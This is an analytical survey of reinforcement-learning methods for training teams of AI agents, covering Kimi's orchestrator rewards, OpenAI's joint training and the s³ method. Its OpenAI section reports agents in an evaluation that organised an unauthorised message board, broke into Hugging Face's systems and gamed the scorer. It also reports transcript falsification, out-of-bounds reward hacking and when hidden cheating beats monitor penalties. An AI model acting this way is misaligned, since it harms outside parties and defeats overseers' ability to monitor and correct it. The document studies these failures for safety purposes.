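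The main drawback of freezing the sub-agents is that they don't improve. If they tend to stop searching too early, or bury the important finding in a long message, training on the reward for the final answer won't change those habits. The orchestrator can learn to write instructions that work around them. It may also learn not to delegate work that better-trained sub-agents could do, much as an agent in Park and colleagues' game learned not to share ideas with a partner that rarely shared. Methods that train the whole team try to avoid this drawback. It is probably smaller for Kimi than for a team of weak models, because Kimi's sub-agents can already search and use tools. Moonshot says that freezing makes training more robust, but it published no comparison with sub-agents that also learned.

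### Three reward terms

The orchestrator's reward is

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the two bonuses.

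The bonus for parallel work is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself, one step at a time. Suppose it initially solves 40% of tasks alone but only 30% when it delegates, because it gives sub-agents poor instructions. With practice, it would solve 60% by delegating. Rewarding only the result reinforces working alone, so the orchestrator delegates less and never gets that practice. With a bonus of 0.2 for creating sub-agents, delegation earns an average reward of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for working alone.

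But the orchestrator can also collect that bonus by creating sub-agents with pointless tasks and doing the work itself, which earns $0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60$. Moonshot calls this *spurious parallelism* and added the reward for finished subtasks to prevent it. The next table continues the invented example, with both weights at 0.2.

| What the orchestrator does | Result | Bonus for sub-agents | Bonus for finished subtasks | Total |
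|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Delegates real work, 90% of it finished | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Assigns pointless work, 20% of it finished, and works alone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Assigns trivial work, all of it finished, and works alone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The third term rewards real delegation more than pointless subtasks that the sub-agents fail to finish. It does not discourage easy, pointless subtasks, such as looking up today's date, which get the highest reward. How well the term works therefore depends on what counts as finishing a subtask, which Moonshot does not explain.

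Moonshot gradually lowers the weights on both bonuses to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result. An orchestrator that has learned to solve 60% of tasks by delegating will keep delegating, because it would solve only 40% alone. Permanent bonuses would distort its choices. If it solved a task 90% of the time alone and 80% of the time with help, a bonus of 0.2 would give delegation the higher expected reward.

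The bonuses matter most on hard tasks early in training. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the reward for a correct result doesn't distinguish between them. But if four of them delegated and earned a bonus of 0.2, the average reward is 0.1, so those four have an advantage of +0.1 and the others −0.1. GRPO would divide these by the standard deviation, turning them into +1 and −1. The algorithm in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the average without dividing, which keeps the bonuses in proportion to the reward for a correct result.

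Removing the bonuses ends the reward for pointless sub-agents but does not penalise them. If a useless sub-agent does not affect the result, attempts with and without it receive the same reward on average, so training does little to discourage such sub-agents. Moonshot reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. The rise in accuracy is encouraging, but the rise in parallel work is hard to interpret because training rewarded it directly.

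### Critical steps

Moonshot also limited how long each attempt could run, and it measured length in *critical steps*, the number of steps in the longest chain of work. An attempt consists of stages. In each one, the orchestrator acts, either by using a tool itself or by launching a group of sub-agents that run at the same time. If $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by sub-agent $i$, then

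$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to look at the task and another to launch three sub-agents, which then take 4, 6 and 10 steps. The first stage counts as 1 critical step and the second as $1 + 10 = 11$, for a total of 12, although the team took 22 steps. If the orchestrator had split the longest job between two sub-agents with 5 steps each, the team would still have taken 22 steps, but the critical steps would fall to $2 + 6 = 8$. Splitting the four-step job instead would leave the critical steps at 12.

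Under a limit of 15 critical steps, this team could finish the task, but a single agent that needed 22 steps could not. Unlike the two bonuses, this advantage for parallel work does not fade during training. Moonshot also chose training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts included no instruction to work in parallel. But an orchestrator that trains mostly on tasks suited to delegation gets little practice at recognising tasks it should do alone.

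Critical steps measure delay, not total work. Adding a fourth sub-agent that takes nine steps would leave the example at 12 critical steps but raise the total from 22 to 31. Adding dozens more would still leave it at 12 critical steps, as long as none took more than ten steps. The measure also only roughly tracks elapsed time, because a quick search and a slow program each count as one step.

### Benchmark scores and time savings

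Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers take long web searches to find. WideSearch requires the agent to collect large sets of facts, and its score combines the share of requested items the agent found with the share of its reported items that were right. The third benchmark is Moonshot's own and includes mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of more than 100,000 words. Moonshot reported all the scores itself.

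| Benchmark | One agent | Agent Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| BrowseComp, with context management for the single agent | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

In the first row, Moonshot counted an attempt as a failure if the single agent's context filled up. In the second, the harness discarded the history and let the agent carry on. This change removes about four-fifths of the swarm's lead, so most of the 17.8 points probably come from having more context to work with, not from better coordination. The single agent also had no context management on WideSearch, so some of the gain there may have the same cause. Moonshot designed many of the tasks in its own benchmark to favour parallel work, so the gain there is weak evidence of how much the swarm would help on ordinary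 tasks.

The swarm could also do far more searching than a single agent. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps, but each sub-agent had up to 100, so ten sub-agents could take 1,000 steps between them. Moonshot did not compare the swarm with one agent allowed the same total amount of work. It also ran BrowseComp only once, though it averaged its WideSearch scores over four runs.

Moonshot also did not test the same model with the sub-agent tools but without PARL, so the table doesn't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of giving it helpers. It reported no runs that left out one of the bonuses. Moonshot released the model's weights, so outsiders can test the finished orchestrator, but they would need a version from before PARL training to measure what PARL added. In Zhang's collection of works on multi-agent training, Kimi K2.5 is the only industrial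 system whose developer explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, but Zhang considers the published details of the optimiser, data and ablations too sparse to reproduce the result.

The time savings are easier to attribute to parallel work. On WideSearch, Moonshot measured how long each system took to reach a given score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. The swarm was 3 times as fast at the lowest target and 4.5 times as fast at the highest. It reduced waiting time, but total computation may well have gone up.

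### Kimi K2.6 and K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. According to the launch post, *Kimi K2.6*, the swarm can use up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. If a swarm used its whole allowance, each sub-agent would take about 13 steps on average, down from 15, so the new limits allow more sub-agents but not longer work by each one. Moonshot does not say in the post whether or how it changed the orchestrator's training, so Zhang treats these numbers as claims about the product and not as evidence about training.

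The benchmark scores suggest that the larger limits made little difference to the swarm's lead over a single agent. On BrowseComp, K2.6 scored 86.3% as a swarm and 83.2% as a single agent with context management, a gap of 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for K2.5. Within three months, improvements to the model had brought a single agent past the previous swarm on both public benchmarks. With context management, the single K2.6 agent beat the K2.5 swarm by almost 5 points on BrowseComp and by 80.8% to 79.0% on WideSearch.

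The product page, Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, advertises that the swarm "completes tasks approximately 4.5× faster than single-agent execution". In the K2.5 report, 4.5× was the largest time saving at any target on a single benchmark, so it is a poor estimate of the typical saving.

K2.6 also introduced Claw Groups, a research preview in which the orchestrator directs agents that run on other models, as well as people. The orchestrator matches tasks to their skills and reassigns work when an agent fails or stalls. This coordination is harder than in PARL as Moonshot described it for K2.5, where the sub-agents were frozen checkpoints that the orchestrator could adapt to. As evidence, Moonshot cites its own use of Claw Groups to produce marketing material, but it gives no measurements.

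Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes more than 20 sub-agents working at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events, but gives no Agent Swarm scores and no details of how the model learned to delegate. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists reinforcement learning among the highlights of post-training, but that does not establish whether Moonshot kept the frozen sub-agents or the three reward terms.

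K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp using its million-token context with no context management, and 91.2% when the harness compacted the history. Moonshot mentions no swarm for either score, and both are higher than the K2.6 swarm's 86.3%. A longer context removes one reason to use a swarm, since a single agent can retain much more of its search, but a swarm still saves time.

Moonshot AI also warns that K3 can be too proactive. When a user's intention is unclear, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. In a swarm, the orchestrator can pass such a decision to every sub-agent as an instruction. The sub-agents see the original conversation only if the orchestrator includes it. Without it, they have little chance of noticing that the user asked for something else.

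## OpenAI's jointly trained agents and the Hugging Face incident, 2026

OpenAI, like Moonshot, trains agents to work together, but it has not published a reward formula as Moonshot did for its orchestrator. Most of what outsiders know comes from September 2026 interviews with Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, and from reports on a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

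### What OpenAI has disclosed

Understanding AI summarised Brown's interviews in October. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments that contain other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to work together towards objectives. Brown said this training was very difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He credited the later success mainly to more general and more powerful models, but didn't say what else had changed.

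The purpose of using several agents is speed. In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown says that a model does better the longer it thinks, but that users won't wait years for an answer. Several agents can do the thinking in parallel, though less efficiently, because no single agent has all the context.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a model with the official collaboration tool can launch a few sub-agents, delegate tasks to them and exchange information with them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company enables these features for only a fraction of samples. The company intends its agents to remain isolated in most training and evaluation settings.

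None of these accounts describes the reward. "Encouraged to achieve objectives together" could mean a team reward, individual rewards with a bonus for helping, or a reward for the orchestrator alone. The accounts also don't specify whether OpenAI trains the sub-agents or freezes them, how it divides credit, or whether any of the reward depends on the messages. These choices matter for explaining the incident because a team reward can train an agent to give up its own success for a teammate's, while a purely individual reward gives it no reason to do so.

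### The incident of July 2026

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. An agent proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data it should be able to obtain only through the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own task and no permission to communicate. Many nevertheless set up a message board in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

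Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

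The agents organised the work themselves. The one that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a larger budget took over its notes and became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. The agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into "lanes".

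The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, such as naming an owner, asking others to hold off, and allowing vetoes, but these worked unevenly. When an agent whose files were missing from a shared store did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then restored the files. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody did.

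METR used a model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
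| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were interested in the scorer because they wrongly expected it to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They had got this idea from reading the ExploitGym paper. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how to get past the transcript check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI says that their efforts did not improve the score.

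GPT-5.6 Sol made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them in detail. The model had taken part in the incident, and METR found it unreliable as an analyst. The counts are therefore better evidence of which motives were more common than of exactly how often each occurred.

### What a check on the result left out

ExploitGym was an evaluation, so its scores did not update the model. OpenAI found the link to rewards when it later reviewed training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time, but the interface did not let it set the time. The agent took control of parts of the environment it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and earned a positive reward. The check on the post could not distinguish this from a permitted method. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased during a training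 run that contributed to the research model.

ExploitGym itself probably credited many answers that agents had obtained by unintended methods. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. At 30%, about 269 of the 898 tasks would be impossible to solve as intended, yet OpenAI's models had together produced correct answers for all but 198 tasks. If the estimate is right, the models must have found the answer some other way for at least 71 of the impossible tasks.

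The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A score that depends only on the result gives an agent no reason to stop when a task is impossible, because stopping earns 0 and any forbidden method with some chance of passing earns more on average.

A check on the result also doesn't score messages separately. Suppose an agent asks another for an answer through an unofficial channel, receives it and submits it. If the answer is correct, training that assigns one advantage to the whole attempt will reinforce the request along with the rest of the attempt. OpenAI found rare cases during training in which agents communicated without the official tool. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant over the run it examined, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

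The score did not include harm to Hugging Face. In the weighted sum used for the pricing experiments, outsiders had a weight of zero. Replacing individual scores with a team reward would leave that weight at zero and could make the problem worse. Suppose designers penalize an agent 5 points for breaking into an outsider's system, and the break-in reveals a trick that lets agents pass impossible tasks. With an individual reward, the trick is worth at most 1 point to the agent, so the penalty deters it. If the reward is the sum of 200 agents' scores, the trick could be worth up to 200 points, and the same penalty would hardly deter the agent. A penalty for harming others therefore has to grow with the number of agents that could benefit.

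### Whether joint training caused the behaviour

Neither OpenAI nor METR has established that joint training caused the incident. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging began when the agents generalised from training with the collaboration tool, where working with other agents is beneficial. 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese account of Patel's interview, reports that Brown suspects the same. He thinks the behaviour carried over from training, where the agents had met others only in highly cooperative settings. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Pathways AI calls multi-agent training the likely reason for the group's coherence, but offers no evidence.

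The best evidence for Brown's suspicion is how the agents helped each other. Each had its own task and score, so an agent trained only on individual rewards had reason to take help but not to give it. METR noticed no free-riding of this kind. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and to help others, some ran experiments that were likely to end their own attempts. A team reward could teach agents to help each other in this way.

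Many of the agents that took these risks to help others thought they had little to lose, though, because their task was impossible or because they had already seen the flag in a way they expected to be penalized for. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Agents could also have learned to help without a team reward, either from human writing in pretraining or from being trained to assist users.

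A more direct explanation is that training rewarded some agents for using an unauthorised board. The research model was still in training in May and June, when agents were already using an earlier board of this kind. The July agents would then have been partly repeating what had worked before. Serious unauthorised communication increased during training, which fits this explanation, but the increase would also fit if the habit began with the official tool and training then reinforced it.

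A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with cooperative multi-agent environments and one without, and blocking unofficial channels for both. The developer would then compare how often each copy started or joined an unauthorised group in a safe simulation. OpenAI reported no such comparison in its two August accounts.

### Values and numbers

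Brown blames the model's values rather than the use of many agents. According to 许, he also defends training agents to be highly cooperative. He argues that the alternative is to train them as opponents that deceive one another, while cooperation turns the problem of aligning 1,000 agents into one of aligning a single group. He acknowledges that people at OpenAI disagree about this.

The opposing concern is that cooperation makes a group with bad aims more capable. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI says that pooling work across separate evaluations made the agents much more capable than any one of them was individually. This concern is compatible with Brown's diagnosis, because better values would have prevented the attack and isolation would have limited what agents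 with these values could do.

But treating the agents as one group also means that a rare failure can spread. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. With a 0.01% chance per agent, it is still about 10%. If the others tend to join in, one agent's bad decision can lead to a group attack. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as already established on the board, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Brown says the rate at which models cheat or scheme in alignment tests must be close to zero, and that 1% is not low enough.

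A few agents did resist. Some left the board after describing the activity as unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent paused over unauthorised code but continued when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some saw no way to do so, while others thought it wasn't their task.

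A model can learn to cooperate with teammates its user has authorised while distrusting instructions from anyone else. Brown's choice between cooperative and deceitful agents also leaves out this middle option. OpenAI says it is now building environments to train this behaviour.

### Penalising bad conduct

OpenAI also plans to use reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour throughout reinforcement learning. Whether a penalty works depends on how often the developer detects the behaviour. Suppose cheating always passes the test and earns 1, while honest attempts succeed with probability $s$. A monitor catches cheating with probability $q$, wrongly flags an honest attempt with probability $f$, and subtracts a penalty $P$ each time. Honesty earns more when

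$$s - fP > 1 - qP, \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{1-s}{q-f},$$

as long as $q$ is greater than $f$. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them, a penalty of 0.8 is enough to deter cheating that it catches 90% of the time. For cheating that it catches only 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 8.75.

With a penalty of 2, open cheating earns −0.80 on average, honest work earns 0.26 and hidden cheating earns 0.80. Training would reduce open cheating but favour hidden cheating over honest work. A larger penalty could fix this, but it would also increase the reward lost to each false alarm.

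Impossible tasks need a different reward, because no honest attempt can succeed. OpenAI plans to reward agents for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. That reward has to depend on whether the task is actually broken. If success earned 1, failure earned 0 and stopping always earned 0.3, an agent would earn more by giving up on any task it solves less than 30% of the time.

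It is uncertain how much of this training carries over to other situations. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk from before the incident that FAR.AI lists under Brown's name, the speaker warns against adding only a little alignment training at the end, because the model might learn to recognise the alignment tasks and behave well only on them. In OpenAI's later preliminary experiments, the company's production software and instructions reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is a large practical benefit, but it also means that good behaviour in the product is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a research environment.

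### Judging the whole transcript

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Such a grader could have withheld the reward from the agent that changed the post's time by forbidden means. But the July agents already expected a grader to read their transcripts, and many responded by looking for ways to falsify them. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in doing this, and that agents had successfully altered about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations were small tests.

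OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the records METR received. Either way, a transcript is only useful for grading if the agent cannot change it.

The grader must also interpret transcripts correctly. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review suggested that the concern might be overstated because the other agents on the board had approved the change. A grader that treats the group's approval as permission would reward behaviour it is supposed to prevent.

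Reading everything also takes a lot of computation. METR used about $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Routine grading should cost less than METR's investigation, which searched the same transcripts repeatedly, but many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens. Grading each one separately would also miss some group behaviour. An agent that posts "GO" may appear to have done little until the grader reads what another agent did next.

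### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

The agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, but METR found that they didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, where they often wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the agents had not learned to worry about scorers reading it. It also considers other explanations, including what the agents had read about ExploitGym.

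This openness is useful for oversight. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read the reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Those monitors were not running on the July evaluations. If their verdicts became part of the reward, a model could earn more by leaving its intentions out of its reasoning, as in the penalty example. Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning removes that direct incentive, but graders will then sometimes reward an attempt in which the model openly admits to cheating.

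Developers can still act on such an admission without penalising it. They can fix the loophole, so that neither open nor hidden cheating works there any more. Discarding only the attempts in which the model admits to cheating would be worse, because those in which it hides the cheating would stay in the training data. Brown warns that every intervention based on the model's reasoning, however careful, puts a little pressure on the model to hide that reasoning. 许 reports him as saying that reasoning already shows signs of becoming harder to monitor, for reasons OpenAI is still trying to understand.

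Deciding whether to grade messages between agents is harder, because the messages reveal plans and also cause other agents to act. Grading them could teach agents to make harmful requests sound harmless. Without grading, an agent receives no penalty for a harmful instruction if the result passes.

Training can also make text harder for people to read even when the model has no incentive to hide anything. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Messages between agents on a team could become hard to read in the same way, because the team's success depends on whether another agent understands them, not on whether a person does.

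METR's researchers already struggled to interpret the July messages without a lot of surrounding context, while other agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Training may have made the messages obscure, but the board's limit on the length of each entry could also explain it. A better test would reward one team only for its results and another also for writing messages that people can understand, then measure how well people follow each team's messages as training proceeds. Freezing the recipients, as Moonshot did with its sub-agents, may also help keep messages understandable, because an orchestrator then has to write instructions that an unchanged model can understand.

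## Published methods for training whole teams, October and November 2026

OpenAI has not disclosed how it rewards agents that train together, but two research groups published their own methods in autumn 2026. Both methods train every agent in the team, whereas Moonshot froze the sub-agents and trained only the orchestrator. The first, from the AI company General Reasoning, gives each team a leader. The second, s³ (Simple Scaling of Swarms), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, lets the agents organise themselves.

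### A leader that hires specialists: Avalon-M1

General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1-Mini with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning from Collective Rewards (RLCR). *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compares RLCR with its own method and describes the model as having 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. One agent acts as chief executive and designs the organisation. It hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles, and can fire them. The agents post messages, keep files in a shared workspace, and can read the full record of any teammate's work.

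RLCR adds up the rewards over all the agents' attempts and trains the whole organisation with one collective advantage. It also penalises an organisation that hires fewer agents than its budget allows. Like Moonshot's bonus for creating sub-agents, the penalty is probably meant to keep the leader practising delegation. It has the same weakness, because a specialist with nothing useful to do still counts as a hire. Summing the rewards can also encourage needless hiring. If a correct result were worth 1 for each agent, a team of nine would earn 9 and a team of three only 3.

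It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the organisation itself. According to Jha and colleagues, General Reasoning acknowledges that a single agent recovers about three fifths of the gain when allowed to think for as many tokens as the team uses. The rest could come from teamwork or from training, because General Reasoning did not train a single agent on the same tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the model was also trained on transcripts from another model, GLM-5.2, and there are no separate results for the two stages. Since any agent can read everything its teammates did, some of the gain might come from one agent seeing all the work. Jha and colleagues have a competing method to promote, but their main objection is based on General Reasoning's own figures.

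RLCR also stands for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, an unrelated method that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced. That method trains a single model to state how confident it is in its answer, and subtracts a Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and correctness, from the reward. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.04 if it states 20%.

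### How s³ agents communicate

An s³ team consists of $N$ copies of one model with no leader, roles or turn order. All the agents work at the same time, each on its own copy of the task. They use one tool to send a message to a single teammate or to everyone, and another to read incoming messages. Agents cannot see each other's reasoning or tool results, so they learn about their teammates' work only through these messages.

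When a message arrives, the harness shows the recipient who sent it but not its contents. An agent that is busy writing sees this notice within 1,024 tokens, because the harness generates text in pieces of at most that length. An agent that has stopped working uses no tokens until a message wakes it. In every attempt, the agents get new names, drawn at random from agent_1 to agent_64, which keeps the model from learning a rule such as "agent_1 decides".

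The agents still get some help with organising themselves. The prompt suggests useful kinds of message, and in one of the two test tasks it includes an example of a message to the whole team. In the other task, the model first learned from scripted demonstrations of teamwork.

### The team reward

Each agent may generate up to $L$ tokens, including its messages. Let $T$ be the number that all $N$ agents generated together, and $u$ the share of the team's total allowance that they used. If $S$ is 1 when at least one agent gets the right result and 0 otherwise, every agent receives

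$$R = S\,(1 - \lambda u), \qquad u = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{T}{NL}\Big), \qquad \lambda = 0.25.$$

Four agents with 8,192 tokens each have 32,768 tokens in total. If they succeed after using 16,384, they earn a reward of $1 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. If they succeed after using all of them, they earn 0.75. A failure earns 0 however many tokens they use, so any success earns at least 0.75 more than a failure.

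Penalizing failed attempts for the tokens they use would reward a failing team for giving up early. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, the formula above gives each a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing to GRPO training. With a token penalty on failures, their rewards would differ only because of length, and training would reinforce the team that quit first. This would happen most often on the hardest problems, where the model most needs to keep trying.

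Jha and colleagues count only the best of the agents' results. The next table shows why other ways of combining the results would teach the agents something different. The table leaves out token use.

| Agents with the right answer | Best result | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Summing the agents' scores gives a larger team a higher reward just for having more agents. Averaging them rewards each agent for being right itself, which encourages all of them to solve the whole problem separately and then argue until they agree. When only the best result counts, three agents in a team of four can spend their time on unlikely leads or on gathering information for the fourth. The reward penalizes token use as a share of an allowance that grows with the team, so an extra agent that contributes nothing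 lowers the reward only if it writes more than its teammates do on average.

### Comparing teams instead of agents

Eight separate teams attempt each problem, and GRPO computes advantages from the eight team rewards. Suppose two teams succeed, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.875, and the other six fail and get 0. The mean is 0.228 and the standard deviation is 0.396, so the advantages are +1.82 and +1.64 for the successful teams and −0.58 for each failed team. Every token that any member of the first team wrote, whether in a message, a tool call or private reasoning, gets +1.82. The update masks the messages an agent received, as it does tool results.

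This comparison replaces individual credit, so the algorithm doesn't need the extra runs that a difference reward requires. If successful teams report their findings more often than failed ones, training reinforces reporting. As with any team reward, an idle agent in a winning team is still rewarded, here with +1.82, but Jha and colleagues trained with only four agents, which keeps the noise from teammates small.

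Once a team reliably succeeds at a task, the token penalty affects training much more than its weight of 0.25 suggests. If all eight teams succeed, with four using 12% of their token budget and four using 20%, their rewards are 0.97 and 0.95. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, so training pushes for brevity as hard as it earlier pushed for success.

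### Pooling private numbers

In the first task, each of four agents receives a whole number from 1 to 99, written out in English, and does not know the others' numbers. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four in ascending order. Sorting is easy, but an agent must first collect the numbers, keep track of whose is whose, and wait until every agent has reported.

The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters. Training took 200 updates, each using 32 problems with eight teams per problem. For comparison, Jha and colleagues trained one model by imitation, raising the probability of everything that its own successful teams had written. They trained another with individual rewards, which an agent received only when its own list was correct. All three models had the same number of attempts to learn from. The researchers then tested each model six times on 32 new problems.

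| Training method | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1.6% | 93.2% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 1.6% | 34.9% |
| Individual reward | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Early in training, about 3% of teams succeeded, or roughly eight of the 256 in each update. With imitation, the model copied those teams' redundant messages along with the useful ones and learned nothing from the other 248 teams. Training with a team reward also used the failing teams, by lowering the probability of what they did.

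Records of about 51,000 teams show how the successful method developed. At first, around half of the teams had an agent that never sent its number, and most of the rest exchanged numbers one to one. In a few teams, every agent happened to announce its number once to everybody. These teams succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that talked one to one about the same problem, so training reinforced this approach. By the end, about 80% of teams worked this way, and a team sent 4.19 announcements on average, close to the minimum of one per agent.

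The agents also learned to send their numbers before doing anything else. Early in training, they typically wrote 700 to 880 words of reasoning before their first action. A teammate's message often arrived in the meantime, and the agent turned to its inbox. About 40% of agents interrupted in this way never sent their own number, compared with about 12% of the others. By the end of training, the reasoning before the first action was down to 65 words, and every agent sent its number before a message could interrupt it.

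The result is partly due to the prompt, which instructed agents to share their numbers and included a sample announcement with the number forty-two. Forty-two made up 25% of all misstated numbers, which suggests that the models relied on the example. Training made the agents reliable at a procedure they had largely been shown, which is a smaller achievement than inventing one. Most of the remaining failures were recording errors. In 71% of the teams that failed late in training, an agent received every number but wrote one down wrong.

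### How individual rewards taught agents to keep quiet

With individual rewards, the share of agents that read their messages before sending their own number instead rose from about 20% to 48%, and many agents stopped sending altogether. Late in training, three quarters of the teams that failed included an agent that had never sent a message.

Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone benefits if all contribute but each player does better by leaving it to the others. An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, and if exactly one agent stays silent, only that agent can know all four numbers. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. But teams with a silent agent succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams working on the same problem. An individual reward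 therefore reinforces silence, because it reflects the agent's own accuracy and not the team's success.

GRPO's advantage calculation probably made the dilemma worse. For this control, it compared each agent with all 32 agents working on the problem, including its teammates. Suppose seven teams fail completely, and in the eighth all four agents share their numbers and answer correctly. Ignoring the token cost, each of the four has an advantage of +2.65. If one of them withholds its number, only that agent can answer correctly. The average reward then falls, and the agent's advantage rises to +5.57. Its own reward is unchanged, but training reinforces its behaviour about twice as strongly. A baseline taken only from other teams would not fall when teammates fail, so individual rewards might do somewhat better than 12.5% with a different calculation.

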